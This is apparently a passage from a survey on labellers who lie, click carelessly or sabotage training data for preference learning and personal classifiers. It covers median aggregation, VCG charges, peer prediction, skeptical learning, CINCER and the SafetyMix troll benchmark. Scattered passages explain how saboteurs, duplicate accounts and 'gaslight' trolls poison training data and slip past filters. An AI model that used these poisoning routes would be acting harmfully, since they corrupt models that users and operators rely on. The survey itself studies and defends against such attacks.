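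In such a box, the best model has every positively weighted feature at its maximum and every negatively weighted feature at its minimum. Training then amounts to a separate yes-or-no vote on each feature, and with only two options, nobody gains by voting for the one they like less. The assumption fails in the two-labeller example, where more accuracy requires less politeness. Many real features also conflict, such as brevity and completeness.

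The system does not see the weights directly, so the algorithm, called Pessimistic Median of MLEs, has to allow for errors in estimating them:

1. For each labeller, find the weights that best explain their choices (the maximum likelihood estimate, or MLE).
2. Surround this estimate with a region that very probably contains the weights behind the labeller's choices.
3. Pick one point from each labeller's region and take the median for each feature separately. Do this for every possible combination of points.
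4. Score each candidate model by its reward under the least favourable of these medians.
5. Choose the model with the highest score.

If the system knew each labeller's reported weights exactly, honesty would be a best choice under this method. With estimated weights, a random error may give a feature's median the wrong sign, and a labeller can sometimes reduce that risk by exaggerating. The possible gain from lying is at most of the order of

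*κ* × √(*d* / *n*)

where *κ* is larger if the labeller's comparisons leave some possible models poorly tested. Four times as many comparisons halve this limit. Labellers cannot improve their position through *κ*, because it depends on the questions and not on their answers. Exaggerating the size of a weight without changing its sign also does not weaken the guarantee on the quality of the finished model.

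According to that guarantee, the average reward falls short of the best possible by at most the order of √(*d* / *k*) + *κ*\* × *k*√(*d* / *n*), where *κ*\* measures how well the comparisons test the best model. The first term is meant to vanish as the number of labellers, *k*, grows, because the proof assumes that the median weight approaches the average weight. This holds if opinions are spread symmetrically, but not if they are skewed. Suppose 60% of labellers give a feature a weight of −1 and 40% give it +4. The average is +1, so the algorithm should increase the feature, but it reduces it because the median is −1. Adding more labellers would not correct this. The second term grows with *k*, so each labeller must answer more questions as the group gets larger.

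### Voting on one question at a time

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, ignore estimation errors and consider a model that chooses between two answers to each question. If labellers vote on each question separately, and extra votes for an answer never make the model less likely to give it, no labeller can gain by lying. Random dictatorship, which picks a labeller at random for each question and follows that person's preference, meets both conditions. A single fixed model can match its average results as closely as desired by giving each answer with a suitable probability.

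In the worst case, random dictatorship can lose an unlimited amount of total reward. The loss is large when a few people feel very strongly about something and a large majority weakly prefers the opposite. Wojtowicz and colleagues applied the rule to people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot answers. It lost only a limited share of the highest possible total reward, because this pattern did not arise. This is encouraging for using the rule to get honest labels, but the calculation assumed the recorded choices were honest and did not test whether people would lie. Some of the 2,387 people in the chatbot data would still have been worse off under the rule than with a model that answered at random.

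The same paper finds that ordinary RLHF, which pools everyone's votes without recording who cast them, can itself be strategyproof if training uses the same mix of questions that the finished model will face and labellers always pick the answer they prefer. Real labellers are less consistent, so one could gain influence by always picking an answer they only slightly prefer. The results from Kleine Buening's team and Wojtowicz's therefore do not contradict each other. Both methods that Kleine Buening's team breaks rely on estimated strengths of preference, which labellers have much more room to distort than a vote for one of two answers.

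### Paying labellers to predict each other

Money can also make honesty worthwhile, even where nobody can check the answers. However, the obvious scheme of paying two labellers when they agree rewards the expected answer instead of the honest one. Suppose labellers find 75% of a chatbot's replies acceptable. A labeller who finds a reply acceptable expects the next labeller to agree 80% of the time, while one who finds a fault expects the next to find a fault only 40% of the time. If agreement pays €1, a labeller who finds a fault earns 40 cents on average by reporting it and 60 cents by hiding it.

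Peer prediction fixes this by paying labellers for how well their reports predict someone else's. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites Miller and colleagues (2005) for this approach and Prelec (2004) for a related one, the Bayesian truth serum. In the example, the payer converts the report "acceptable" into a forecast of 80% that the other labeller will also say "acceptable", and "faulty" into a forecast of 60%. The payment is €1 minus the square of the forecast's error:

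| Labeller's report | Other labeller says "acceptable" | Other labeller says "faulty" |
|---|---|---|
| "Acceptable" | €0.96 | €0.36 |
| "Faulty" | €0.84 | €0.64 |

A labeller who finds a fault now expects 0.6 × 84 + 0.4 × 64 = 76 cents for reporting it and 0.6 × 96 + 0.4 × 36 = 72 cents for hiding it. A labeller who finds the reply acceptable expects 84 cents for saying so and 80 cents for lying. Honesty earns four cents more in both cases, as long as the other labeller is honest. This guarantee is weaker than the median's, which holds whatever the other labellers do.

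If every labeller says "acceptable" without reading anything, each earns 96 cents, compared with an average of 82 cents when everyone is honest. No labeller has a reason to switch alone, because one who reports a fault gets 84 cents instead of 96. The payer pays more than it would for honest labels and receives no information.

Even without a conspiracy, a labeller may have little financial reason to read the replies. If everyone else is honest, always saying "acceptable" earns 81 cents on average, only one cent less than reading them. Multiplying all payments by ten would raise the reward for reading to ten cents, but each label would then cost about €8. The payer must also know the 80% and 60% figures in advance, and if they come from earlier labels, those labels must have been honest.

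The Bayesian truth serum works without the payer knowing these figures. It asks each person for an answer and a forecast of how many others will give each answer, then rewards answers that are more common than people predicted. If 40% say "faulty" when the typical forecast was 30%, that answer scores log(0.40 / 0.30), or about 0.29, while the 60% who say "acceptable" against a forecast of 70% score about −0.15. The scheme also rewards accurate forecasts. It assumes that people start from similar expectations and treat their own opinion as some evidence of what others think, so someone who finds a fault expects more people to report one than others do. If everyone colludes to say "acceptable" and predicts that everyone will, the answer scores log(1) = 0, so they gain no bonus, but the payer still learns nothing from their answers.

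### Charging people for their influence

When people want to shape a shared model, the system can charge them for the effect they have on everyone else. The Vickrey–Clarke–Groves (VCG) mechanism, a family of auction rules, is based on this idea. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Mechanism Design for LLM Fine-tuning with Multiple Reward Models*, apply it to groups, such as departments of a company, that share one fine-tuned model. They show that without charges, a group that sees at least some value in every possible answer can gain by understating the value of the one it likes least. With VCG charges, honest reporting is a group's best choice whatever the other groups report.

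A simplified example with two versions of a model shows why. A formal version is worth 5 to the legal department, in thousands of euros. A casual version is worth 3 to marketing and 4 to sales, so casual wins by 7 to 5. Without marketing, formal would have won by 5 to 4, so marketing pays 5 − 4 = 1, the amount its presence costs the other two departments. By the same calculation, sales pays 2. If the legal department exaggerates and reports 8, formal wins, but legal must then pay the 7 that the others lose, for a version worth 5 to it.

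Many people cannot put a price on what they want. *Eliciting Truthful Feedback for Preference-Based Learning via the VCG Mechanism* (Landolt, Maddux and colleagues, 2025) studies households that a grid operator pays to shift their heating or laundry to other times. Each household only says which of two schedules it prefers, and the operator estimates the household's costs from *K* such answers before computing the payments. The paper proves that the most a household can gain by lying shrinks in proportion to 1/√*K*, apart from slowly growing factors. The proof assumes that honest choices follow the same formula as in RLHF and that costs are a weighted sum of known features. A numerical case study without real households supports the result.

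Some auctions for training data lack this protection. In Zhang and Duan's *VickreyFeedback* (2024), four language models offer answers and declare the quality of each, and the buyer pays each of the top two the second-highest declared quality. The runner-up therefore sets its own price. If the declarations are 100, 80, 60 and 40, both winners receive 80, but the runner-up could raise its payment to 99 by declaring 99. The simulations assume honest declarations, and the sellers are language models, so the study provides no evidence on whether auctions make human labellers honest.

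### Paying with influence

Money is awkward to administer, so Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, pay labellers with influence. In each round, labellers report how likely they think it is that one answer is better than another, and the system takes a weighted average of their reports. It later learns which answer was really better and updates each labeller's weight:

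*new weight* = *old weight* × (1 − *α* × *squared error*)

where *α* controls how quickly the weights change. Someone who believes the probability is 60% expects a squared error of 0.24 from reporting 60%, 0.28 from reporting 80% and 0.40 from reporting 100%. Honesty therefore preserves the most weight.

Small changes to the rule can destroy this property. Hao and Duan (2026), in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*, describe a system that assigns a weight of 1 for an error of up to 0.2, 0.5 for an error of up to 0.5, and 0 for any larger error. The same labeller would expect a weight of 0.3 from honestly reporting 60%, but 0.6 from reporting 80%. They also prove that honesty is not the best choice when the system estimates reliability from agreement alone, as EM does, because labellers gain weight by siding with the majority.

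The proof shows that, with five labellers, the system's average squared error is at most 0.12 higher than the best labeller's over 500 rounds, and at most 0.012 higher over 50,000. In a simulation with five labellers of different accuracy, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight after 500 rounds. The simulation tests how well the rule finds accurate people, but not whether strategic people would be honest.

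The rule needs a trusted reference that arrives after the labels. The 2026 paper's examples are road sensors that later confirm a traffic jam and radio records that show whether a channel was in use. The reference doesn't have to be perfect. If it is wrong 5% of the time, the most profitable report differs from the labeller's true belief by at most five percentage points. But questions of taste may never have such a reference.

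The rule also assumes that labellers want influence for its own sake. Kleine Buening and colleagues object that people care about the finished model. Someone who wants to change it could earn a large weight and then abuse it, like the traitors who defeat reputation scores. Whether the median is truthful also depends on what labellers want. Hao and Duan's 2024 paper calls it untruthful because each labeller in its setting wants the system to pick their own report, and so shifts it towards the expected middle. The median is truthful in the example with five people because they care only about the resulting length. The 2026 paper criticises the median only as inaccurate.

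### Saboteurs, duplicate accounts and unpaid users

A saboteur wants the harm itself, so removing the profit from lying does not remove the motive. In the peer-prediction example, someone who reverses every label still earns 78 cents per label, compared with 82 for honest work, so a thousand false labels would cost the saboteur only €40 in lost pay. VCG charges make influence more expensive, but a wealthy saboteur can afford them. In the example with three departments, anyone willing to pay 7 can have the formal version.

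The median limits saboteurs' influence but doesn't change their incentives. If a saboteur joins the five people from the start of this section and requests a length of 1,000, the average rises to about 170, while the median moves only from 4 to 4.5. For a language model, the median protects only the features the designers chose to measure, which are unlikely to include a response to a hidden trigger.

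All these rules also assume that the system knows how many people are using it. The person who wants a length of 9 can bring the median to 9 by opening four extra accounts. Sun and colleagues allow for groups that overstate their size and set charges that make an honest statement the best choice, but these charges do not stop a group from posing as several. If the legal department registers twice and each registration reports 8 for the formal version, formal wins by 16 to 7. If either registration were removed, formal would still win by 8 to 7, so neither changes the outcome by itself and the department pays nothing. In peer prediction, one person with two accounts may be paid when the two agree. Such systems therefore depend on reliable identity checks.

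Unpaid users of a shared chatbot have little to gain from either lying or taking care. A strategyproof rule only ensures that lying doesn't get a user a better result than honesty, so it gives someone who doesn't care about the result no reason to label carefully instead of clicking at random. The operator of a personal system has more reason to be honest, unless they want to damage it.

Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, examine ChatGPT's practice of occasionally showing a user two responses and asking which is better. They note that users have neither a reward nor a duty to answer carefully, and that checked answers are impractical because users write their own questions. Their proposal returns to detection. It takes the two responses from different models, one stronger than the other, and estimates how attentive each user is from how often they pick the stronger model's response:

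*P*(*picks the stronger model*) = 1/2 + *η* × (*μ* − 1/2)

Here *μ* is how often a fully attentive user would pick the stronger model, and *η* is the user's attentiveness, from 0 (random clicking) to 1 (full attention). If *μ* is 0.6, a fully attentive user picks the stronger model about 60 times in 100 and a random clicker about 50 times, each give or take five. The method therefore needs a long history for each user to tell the two apart.

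A single user's votes also cannot separate *η* from *μ*. Someone who picks the stronger model 60% of the time could be fully attentive with *μ* = 0.6, or mostly careless with *μ* = 1 and *η* = 0.2. Cai and Li therefore suggest estimating *μ* from a few dozen comparisons labelled by experts, which again makes the experts the trusted reference. Their method does not account for deliberate lying. If *μ* = 0.6, a user who reverses every choice would pick the stronger model 40% of the time, which would require *η* = −1. The method would treat this user as careless and discard their votes, and would do the same to a sincere user who prefers the weaker model's style.

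## Simulations of a system that questions its only user

In skeptical learning, a system asks its user to reconsider doubtful labels, which it can do even if it has only one user. *Fixing Mislabeling by Human Annotators Leveraging Conflict Resolution and Prior Knowledge* (Zeni, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) tested this on data from students who reported their daily behaviour through a phone app. *Personal Context Recognition from Sensors* (Zhang, 2022), a doctoral thesis from the same team, gives the full algorithm.

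### How the system decides to challenge

Suppose the system has to learn whether a student is at home, at the university or elsewhere. Each round goes as follows:

1. The system reads the phone's sensors and predicts a location.
2. It asks the student for the location if its confidence in the prediction is low. Early on, it asks every time.
3. If the student's label agrees with the prediction, the system stores the label. If not, it compares its confidence in the prediction with its confidence in the student's label.
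4. If the prediction does not win this comparison clearly enough, the system stores the student's label. Otherwise it challenges the student by showing both labels and asking for a final answer.
5. It stores the final answer as the truth, retrains if the prediction was wrong, and updates its records of how often the predictor and the student have been right.

The student can keep the first label, accept the prediction or choose a third label. Nothing checks the final answer.

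The 2019 version makes its predictions with a random forest, a collection of decision trees. Each tree puts the sensor readings through a series of yes-or-no tests and scores the possible labels. The system challenges the student when

*forest's record* × *average score* > *θ* × *student's record*

The forest's record is how often it has been right about the predicted label. The student's record is how often their labels of that kind have matched the final answer, so it falls with every mistake they admit. The student's record starts at 1 and the forest's at 0, so the system accepts every label at first. The experiments set *θ* to 0.2. The system also makes no challenges until the rule would have triggered one in more than 10% of past rounds.

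Suppose the student reports "home", while the trees give the university an average score of 0.70, home 0.20 and elsewhere 0.10. The forest has been right about the university 60% of the time, and the student about home 90% of the time. The left side is then 0.6 × 0.70 = 0.42 and the right side is 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18, so the system challenges the student.

Later versions rely on the margin, which Teso and Vergari (2022), in *Efficient and Reliable Probabilistic Interactive Learning with Structured Outputs*, describe as the most common measure of suspicion:

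*margin* = *P*(*predicted label*) − *P*(*user's label*)

If the scores in the example are probabilities, the margin is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, so the newer rule with a threshold of 0.2 also challenges the label. If the scores were instead 0.45 for the university and 0.40 for home, the margin would be only 0.05 and the newer rule would accept the label. The older rule would still challenge it, because 0.6 × 0.45 = 0.27 exceeds 0.18. The older rule doesn't take into account how plausible the student's label is. The newer rule does, but it leaves out the student's record and so treats someone with fifty admitted mistakes like someone with none.

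### Tests on students' phone data

The data came from 72 students at the University of Trento, whose phones collected sensor readings over two weeks and regularly prompted them to report their location. The researchers derived the true locations from GPS and maps of the university's buildings, and took each student's home to be the place where the student spent most of the night. By this standard, 65 of the 72 students gave wrong labels more than 10% of the time. The researchers could not go back and challenge the students, so they assumed in the simulation that a challenged student always gives the true location.

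For students who were wrong more than 20% of the time, Zhang reports an F1 score of 0.51 for skeptical learning and 0.38 for a system that never challenged labels. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a model finds most cases of each label and is usually right when it predicts that label. Part of the gain follows from the simulation's design, because every challenge to a wrong label produced a correct one. The accuracy of the challenges is more informative, since the GPS data confirmed the system's prediction in most of them.

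*Skeptical Learning* (Zhang, Zeni and colleagues, 2022) compared a revised algorithm with three simpler policies. Challenging every label gave the best predictions, as expected if every challenge yields the correct label. Skeptical learning came fairly close with 13% to 23% as many challenges. For students who were wrong more than 25% of the time, its F1 score was 0.20 higher than that of a system that never challenged.

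The third policy, which discarded every label that conflicted with the model's prediction, gave the worst results for all groups of students. Discarding is the obvious fallback when the user's second answer may be in bad faith, but it also removes the evidence that would correct the model's mistakes.

These results depend on what counts as correct. When Zhang scored the predictions against the students' own labels instead of GPS, challenging made them worse. A student who called both a rented room and their parents' house "home" would be wrong about one by the GPS standard, though both labels are reasonable. Zhang concludes that challenges are pointless if the system is supposed to adapt to the user's own view, as a personal junk filter does.

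### Four types of user

Zhang picked out four common patterns in the students' individual results and illustrated each with one student. One was a reliable student, whose labels nearly always matched the GPS data. The system rarely challenged this student, and its skepticism neither helped nor harmed.

The inattentive student often gave wrong labels, but not consistently, so the system could become confident enough to challenge many of them. This type of user benefited most from the method. The predictable student's labels were wrong in a consistent way, and the model at first learned to reproduce them. After about 190 rounds, once challenges had brought in enough true locations, it predicted the true location better than it predicted the student's label.

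The tricky student ("tricksy" in the thesis) defeated the method by reporting "home" far more often than was true. The model learned to predict "home" in the same situations, so its predictions agreed with the labels and the system seldom issued a challenge. This is the circularity described earlier. The few challenges the system issued almost never exposed a false label. The simulated student would have told the truth whenever challenged, but this didn't help because the system rarely challenged the false labels.

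GPS readings would have shown that this student had a "home" in too many places. The researchers withheld these readings from the system because they used them to define the truth, but a real system could use them as a trusted reference. Nothing in the data shows that the "tricky" student meant to deceive anyone.

### Why the random forest stopped asking

Random forests tolerate wrong labels well but tend to be overconfident. Each tree divides the possible sensor readings into regions and gives every reading in a region the same scores, however far it lies from the training examples. The forest may therefore confidently predict "university" when a student first visits a gym. The system then either doesn't ask where the student is, and so never learns about the gym, or asks and challenges a correct answer. Zhang also found that a long run of identical labels could make the forest so confident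 that the system stopped asking.

Bontempelli, Teso and colleagues (2020), in *Learning in the Wild with Incremental Skeptical Gaussian Processes*, replaced the forest with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain the further a case lies from its training examples. It gives each known label a mean score, *μ*, and gives the case as a whole a standard deviation, *σ*. The system then decides at random whether to ask and, if the answer conflicts with its prediction, whether to challenge:

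*P*(*ask*) = 1 − Φ(*μ*_predicted / *σ*)

*P*(*challenge*) = Φ((*μ*_predicted − *μ*_user) / *σ*)

The function Φ turns a distance in standard deviations into a probability, which is 50% at zero, 84% at one and 98% at two. In a familiar place, *μ* might be 0.6 for the predicted label and 0.1 for the user's label, with a *σ* of 0.5. The system would ask 12% of the time and challenge a conflicting answer 84% of the time. In an unfamiliar place, with *μ* values of 0.1 and 0.05 and a *σ* of 1, it would ask 46% of the time and challenge 52% of the time. This version has no separate training stage and keeps no record of the user's mistakes.

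The first experiment used artificial data points in six clusters, one for each label, and a simulated user who gave a wrong label 10% or 40% of the time. When challenged, this user always kept a correct label, but failed to correct a wrong one with the same probability. Challenging every wrong label would therefore cut the error rate from 40% to 16%, or from 10% to 1%.

The forest did about 5% better than the Gaussian process when errors were rare and the labels arrived in random order. It failed in the other conditions. To match the Gaussian process's F1 score, it had to ask for nearly every label. When limited to as many questions as the Gaussian process, it became overconfident and stopped asking. It did worst when the clusters arrived one after another, as new places do in a person's life. The Gaussian process performed steadily throughout, and its F1 score was close to that of a version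 that challenged every answer.

On the data from the 72 students, the Gaussian process issued only about 15 challenges per student. Its predictions kept improving up to round 200, while the forest's stopped improving after about 70 rounds. But better uncertainty estimates would not expose the tricky student, because in this model *σ* depends on where the training examples lie and not on their labels. False labels therefore make the system as certain as true ones.

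### Showing users their earlier labels

All these versions question only the newest label. A false label that the system accepted early on stays in the training data and makes similar false labels look normal. *Interactive Label Cleaning with Example-based Explanations* (Teso, Giunchiglia and colleagues, 2021) addresses this with CINCER, which shows the user a suspicious new label next to an earlier one that conflicts with it. For example, it might show today's record, labelled "home", beside last Tuesday's from the same Wi-Fi network, labelled "university". The user can change either label or both.

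CINCER treats a label as suspicious if its margin is at least 0.2. It then looks for the stored record that does most to make the new label seem wrong. In principle, it could delete each record in turn, retrain the model and see which deletion most increases the probability of the new label. With 1,000 records, that would take 1,000 retrainings for a single question, so CINCER estimates the effect by giving each stored record *k* a score:

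*score*(*k*) = −*g*(*new*) · *F*⁻¹ · *g*(*k*)

Here *g*, the gradient, lists how the model's error on a record changes as each of the model's parameters increases. If the gradients of the old and new records point in opposite directions, any adjustment that improves the model's fit to the old record worsens its fit to the new one, and the score is high. The matrix *F* accounts for some parameters affecting the predictions more than others.

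In a model with two parameters that matter equally, *F* can be left out. If a new record has the gradient (2, −1), a stored record with the gradient (−1, 1) scores 3 and one with (1, 0.5) scores −1.5, so CINCER would show the first. It considers only stored records that carry the label it has just predicted. At least one of the two labels, the new one or the stored one, is probably wrong.

Teso and colleagues tested CINCER on five standard datasets, covering census incomes, breast tumours, newsgroup posts, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. They corrupted 20% of the training labels at random. CINCER corrected 33% to 80% more labels than methods that did not let the user relabel earlier records, while asking about the same number of questions. Its predictions were also better than theirs. It found about 75% of the wrong labels, compared with 50% for the alternatives, and about a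 third of its corrections were to earlier labels. About 5% of its questions were about pairs in which both labels were already correct.

This is the most direct test of checking labels against a user's own past, but it used an artificial past in which wrong labels were scattered at random. Most of the records similar to a mislabelled one were therefore correct and could expose it. Someone who always labels the gym "library" leaves no such evidence, and when they first truthfully enter "gym", CINCER would show them an old false "library". A user who had decided to be honest could then correct the old record, which earlier versions did not allow, but they could correct only one record at a time. Teso and colleagues suggest extending the method to whole groups of wrong labels.

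### When the user lies again

Every version described so far accepts the user's answer to a challenge as final. Zhang and colleagues explicitly assume a collaborative rather than an adversarial user. In their 2020 paper, Bontempelli and colleagues give the same reason for never contesting a second answer, and attribute most wrong labels to temporary inattention. Their simulated user sometimes erred twice, but the second error was accidental and independent of the first. If the user in the 40% condition were lying and repeated every lie when challenged, the error rate would stay at 40% instead of falling to 16%.

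The 2019 rule would even make the system challenge a careless but honest student more readily than a persistent liar. Suppose two students have each reported "home" 100 times, 20 of them falsely, and the system has challenged all 20 false labels. One student admits every mistake, and their record falls to 0.80. The other insists every time and keeps a perfect record of 1, because the system counts a label as correct if it matches the final answer. The forest's record falls instead, and retraining on the false labels makes the forest less likely to contradict the next one.

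Teso and colleagues warn that CINCER might also give malicious annotators fine control over the training data and so make poisoning possible. CINCER selects records with a large influence on the model, so each challenge shows a saboteur a record worth corrupting. Teso and colleagues do not consider poisoning a problem for personal assistants, because their users benefit from good predictions. That is reasonable if only the user sees the predictions, but less so if, for example, an employer uses them to check where people are.

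Challenges might still discourage casual liars, since lying twice takes more effort. But a spammer in a hurry could accept whatever the system suggests, which would confirm its mistakes. The simulations tested neither possibility, though a later four-week trial challenged real students. Zhang notes that the final answer could come from a separate trusted algorithm, or from friends or people nearby, instead of the user. The system would then have to trust those sources.

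### Feedback from polite and uninformed users

*Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested how misleading feedback affects a model that learns from its user every day. The study used language models small enough to run on a phone and retrained them each night on attempts that appeared successful. In the first experiments, the model bought products for a simulated user in an online shop and took a daily exam scored from 0 to 100. The users were never hostile, but in the later shop experiments some thanked the model warmly after it had failed.

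In 20 of the two-week runs, a second model with fixed parameters read the user's reactions and decided which attempts the system would learn from. In seven of these runs, the system learned from a failed attempt on the first night, and six of the seven ended with scores between 0 and 3. Only one of the other 13 runs ended below 28, and in that run the system never learned from any attempt. The first night provided at most six attempts to learn from, so a single bad one could dominate the training. A saboteur might therefore need very few false labels if they arrive early.

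Letting the model judge its own work was no safer. In five runs where the model judged itself after reading the user's comments, the average score rose from 15 to a peak of 52 around day 6, fell back to 15 by day 14 and was 5 after a year. A run that learned from the true outcomes scored 61 at the end of the year. Kongsilp cautions that larger models may judge themselves better.

An improved version of the fixed reader first checked whether a reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misread 1.0% of polite give-ups and complaints as success, down from 15.8%. The check would not stop a user who lies by saying "perfect" after a failure, because "perfect" is a clear verdict.

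The study's closest test of such a liar is a set of customer-service tasks in which the simulated customers could not see whether the model had done what they asked. They often thanked it sincerely when it had failed. The reader interpreted their reactions correctly, yet 80% of the conversations it accepted were failures. Over 30 days, the share of exam tasks that the larger model completed fell from 23% to 4%. When the model learned only from true successes, the share fell to 13%, but with three runs of each kind, the difference between 4% and 13% could be due to chance.

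## Simulations with many labellers, some of them malicious

A system with many users can compare a suspected user's labels with what it has learned from everyone else, without going back to that user. To test such comparisons, researchers usually take labels they know to be correct and simulate users who corrupt them in a chosen way.

### The SafetyMix benchmark

In 2022, Ju and colleagues at Meta built SafetyMix, a benchmark in which a small language model learns to tell safe chat messages from unsafe ones. It uses 30,000 messages that paid workers wrote for an earlier project, and 10% of them are unsafe. Half the messages are in ordinary language. The workers wrote the other half to be hard to classify, for example by making a message offensive without using swear words.

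Each run trains the model on only 200 messages, about ten per user. Half the users are helpers, who send ordinary messages and label them correctly. The other half are trolls, all of one type. The trained model then classifies 1,000 new messages. Its overall error rate is the average of its error rates on safe and unsafe messages, so random guessing would give 50%.

The filters flag labels that differ from a model's predictions. They split the 200 messages into several parts, train a model on all parts but one, and use it to predict the labels in the part left out, so that each label is compared with the prediction of a model that was not trained on it. Example removal drops every message whose label differs from the prediction. User removal drops everything from any user whose labels differ too often. A combined filter drops the worst users and then the suspicious messages from the remaining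 users. For comparison, Ju and colleagues also removed the trolls' bad data perfectly, which they could do because they knew where it was in the simulation.

| Troll type | No filter | Example removal | Combined filter | Perfect removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary: flips 80% of labels | 31% | 19% | 12% | 8% |
| Master: flips 80%, often on difficult messages | 29% | 18% | 11% | 5% |
| Lazy: labels 80% at random | 16% | 8% | 8% | 6% |
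| Safe: marks everything safe | 21% | 20% | 10% | 6% |
| Unsafe: marks everything unsafe | 22% | 21% | 10% | 5% |
| Gaslight: sends only difficult unsafe messages, marked safe | 21% | 31% | 28% | 5% |

Against ordinary trolls, user removal alone left an error rate of 23%, worse than example removal. These trolls still label 20% of their messages correctly, and removing them discards those correct labels when the model already has little data. Even perfect removal gave an error rate of 8%, compared with 4% when all users were helpers, because it left less data to learn from.

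The combined filter found 83% of the ordinary trolls' bad examples, but 46% of the examples it removed were good. When every user was a helper, the filter raised the error rate from 4% to 5%.

A softer filter gives each message a score that blends the message with its author's record:

*score* = *α* × *f* + (1 − *α*) × *g*

Each message's score is *αf* + (1 − *α*)*g*, where *f* is the probability that the model assigns to the user's label, *g* is the average of *f* over the same user's other messages, and *α* sets how much the message itself counts. The filter removes messages that score below a cut-off. Suppose *α* and the cut-off are both 0.5. A troll whose other labels average 0.3 submits a fairly plausible label, with an *f* of 0.6. The message scores 0.45, so the filter removes it. A helper whose other labels average 0.9 submits a surprising label, with an *f* of 0.2. That message scores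 0.55, so the filter keeps it.

This filter left an error rate of 15% against ordinary trolls and did no harm when all users were helpers. Ju and colleagues also found that scoring users as well as messages worked better in real conversations with Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3.

All these filters work only if most labels are correct. When half the users flip 80% of their labels, 60% of all labels are still correct. Without a filter, the error rate rose to about 50% as the share of flipped labels reached half.

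### Why removal failed against gaslight trolls

Against gaslight trolls, every filter that removed data did worse than no filter. Removing users gave an error rate of 38% and filtering by the blended score gave 30%, compared with 21% for a model trained on all the data.

In a gaslight set, about 100 messages are unsafe but marked safe, and only about ten carry the label "unsafe", all of them from helpers. A model trained on this mixture learns that difficult unsafe messages are safe, so its predictions tend to match the trolls' labels. The student who falsely reported "home" escaped challenges in the same way. Example removal caught only 12% of the false labels, and 29% of the labels it removed were false. In a set of this size, it would have removed about 12 false labels and 29 correct ones. Training draws equally on the two labels, so the ten or so messages marked "unsafe" supply half of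 the examples used in training, and losing even a few correct ones is serious.

This doesn't explain the result for user removal. According to the published figures, it removed 63% of the false labels and no correct ones, yet it had the highest error rate of all. Ju and colleagues suggest that the model may perform worse because its training data contains no difficult unsafe messages with the right label. But perfect removal leaves no such messages either, and it lowered the error rate to 5%.

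### Turning consistent lies into data

Removing a liar's labels wastes information if the liar is consistent. Ilagan therefore kept every label and used the latent class model to estimate each user's error rates. In the 2023 simulations, 50 users labelled 200 messages from the same collection, with five users per message. Either half or 90% of the users were trolls. "Diligent" trolls flipped 80% or 95% of their labels, while "lazy" trolls replaced the same share with random ones. Helpers got 5% of their labels wrong.

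The method was highly accurate even when 90% of users were trolls who flipped 95% of their labels. A majority vote among five users from this group would get only about 2% of messages right. But if the system inverts every troll's labels, those labels are right 95% of the time, and a five-user vote is right 99.9% of the time. Ilagan concludes that diligent trolls are as valuable as helpers and should stay in the data.

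The latent class method gains nothing by inverting the labels of lazy trolls. A troll who answers at random 95% of the time is right in 52.5% of cases, and inverting the labels would make that 47.5%. When 90% of users were like this, more than half the messages had no label from a helper, and the method was highly inaccurate and sometimes worse than a majority vote.

The simulations did not test Ilagan's assumption that most messages are safe, because only 10% or 30% of their messages were unsafe. The assumption would fail on a SafetyMix set with gaslight trolls, where about 110 of the 200 messages are unsafe.

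The method also requires more work from users, who each labelled 20 messages on average, five times as many as if every message needed only one label. Ilagan notes a possible privacy problem, because users may have to read messages from other people's conversations. Accuracy improved with more users per message, but fell when the same number of labels per message came from a larger pool of users, because the system then had less information about each user. Ilagan did not have the computing resources to run the SafetyMix filters on the same data, so the experiments do not show which approach is better.

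### When the model's mistakes count against honest users

In an office, often only one person handles each document, so there are no second opinions to compare. Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues (2020), in *Some people aren't worth listening to*, studied this situation at the bank JP Morgan. A classifier sorts documents by topic, staff correct it, and it retrains on the corrections. Each user receives a trust score:

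*trust* = *labels that agree with the classifier* / *labels given*

The simulations used teams of five and two text collections, one of newsgroup posts and one of Reuters news articles. One user who answered at random did little damage, because random errors partly cancel out. One "confused" user did much more by consistently mistaking one topic for another, which taught the classifier false rules. For example, this user labelled medical posts as computer graphics and posts about space as Middle Eastern politics.

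To deal with the confused user, the system learned only from people whose trust was above the team's average. On the Reuters articles, this worked as well as knowing in advance who was reliable. On the newsgroup posts, it worked less well, and occasionally worse than trusting everyone. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that the classifier's early mistakes made its labels differ from those of reliable users, which lowered their trust scores, so it stopped learning from the people who could have corrected it. The rule also has a weakness when every user is reliable, because some will normally still fall below the average and be ignored.

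Lockhart, Assefa and colleagues note in a follow-up, *SURF* (2020), that some staff may give wrong labels to protest against automation. But the paper is mainly about silence, since a user who doesn't correct a label may agree with it or may be too busy to respond. Counting silence as agreement makes the classifier's errors look like the shared opinion of several people.

The SURF algorithm treats the classifier as one more fallible labeller and estimates how often each user is too busy to respond:

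*P*(*no correction*) = *ε* + (1 − *ε*) × *p*

Here *ε* is the user's busyness and *p* is the probability that the classifier is right. If *p* is 10%, an attentive user should leave the label alone about 10% of the time, and a user who is busy half the time would do so 55% of the time. Often leaving doubtful labels alone therefore suggests that a user is busy.

The experiments used images of handwritten digits. In one condition, the classifier and the users were each wrong 25% of the time, users were busy 30% of the time, and five users saw each image. SURF recovered 98.5% of the true labels, compared with 92% for Dawid and Skene's method. In another condition, 15 users saw every image and always responded, but were wrong 75% of the time. SURF recovered only 58% of the labels, while Dawid and Skene's method recovered all of them. The users' errors followed fixed patterns, so the success of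 Dawid and Skene's method is further evidence that consistent errors are informative. Lockhart and colleagues suspect that SURF misjudged how busy these users were.

### Inferring attention from a choice between two models

Cai and Li used simulations to test their method, which shows chatbot users one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. The method infers a user's attentiveness, *η*, by comparing how often the user picks the stronger model's answer with how often a fully attentive user would, *μ*. An EM algorithm estimates how attentiveness varies among users, then estimates each user's attentiveness.

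The main experiments simulated 400 users with 50 votes each. A reward model represented the attentive user, and each user followed it with probability *η* and otherwise voted at random. The system kept the 80% of users who seemed most attentive and trained a language model on their votes. Filtering raised the trained model's win rate against its original version by one to six percentage points, in one case from 63% to 67%.

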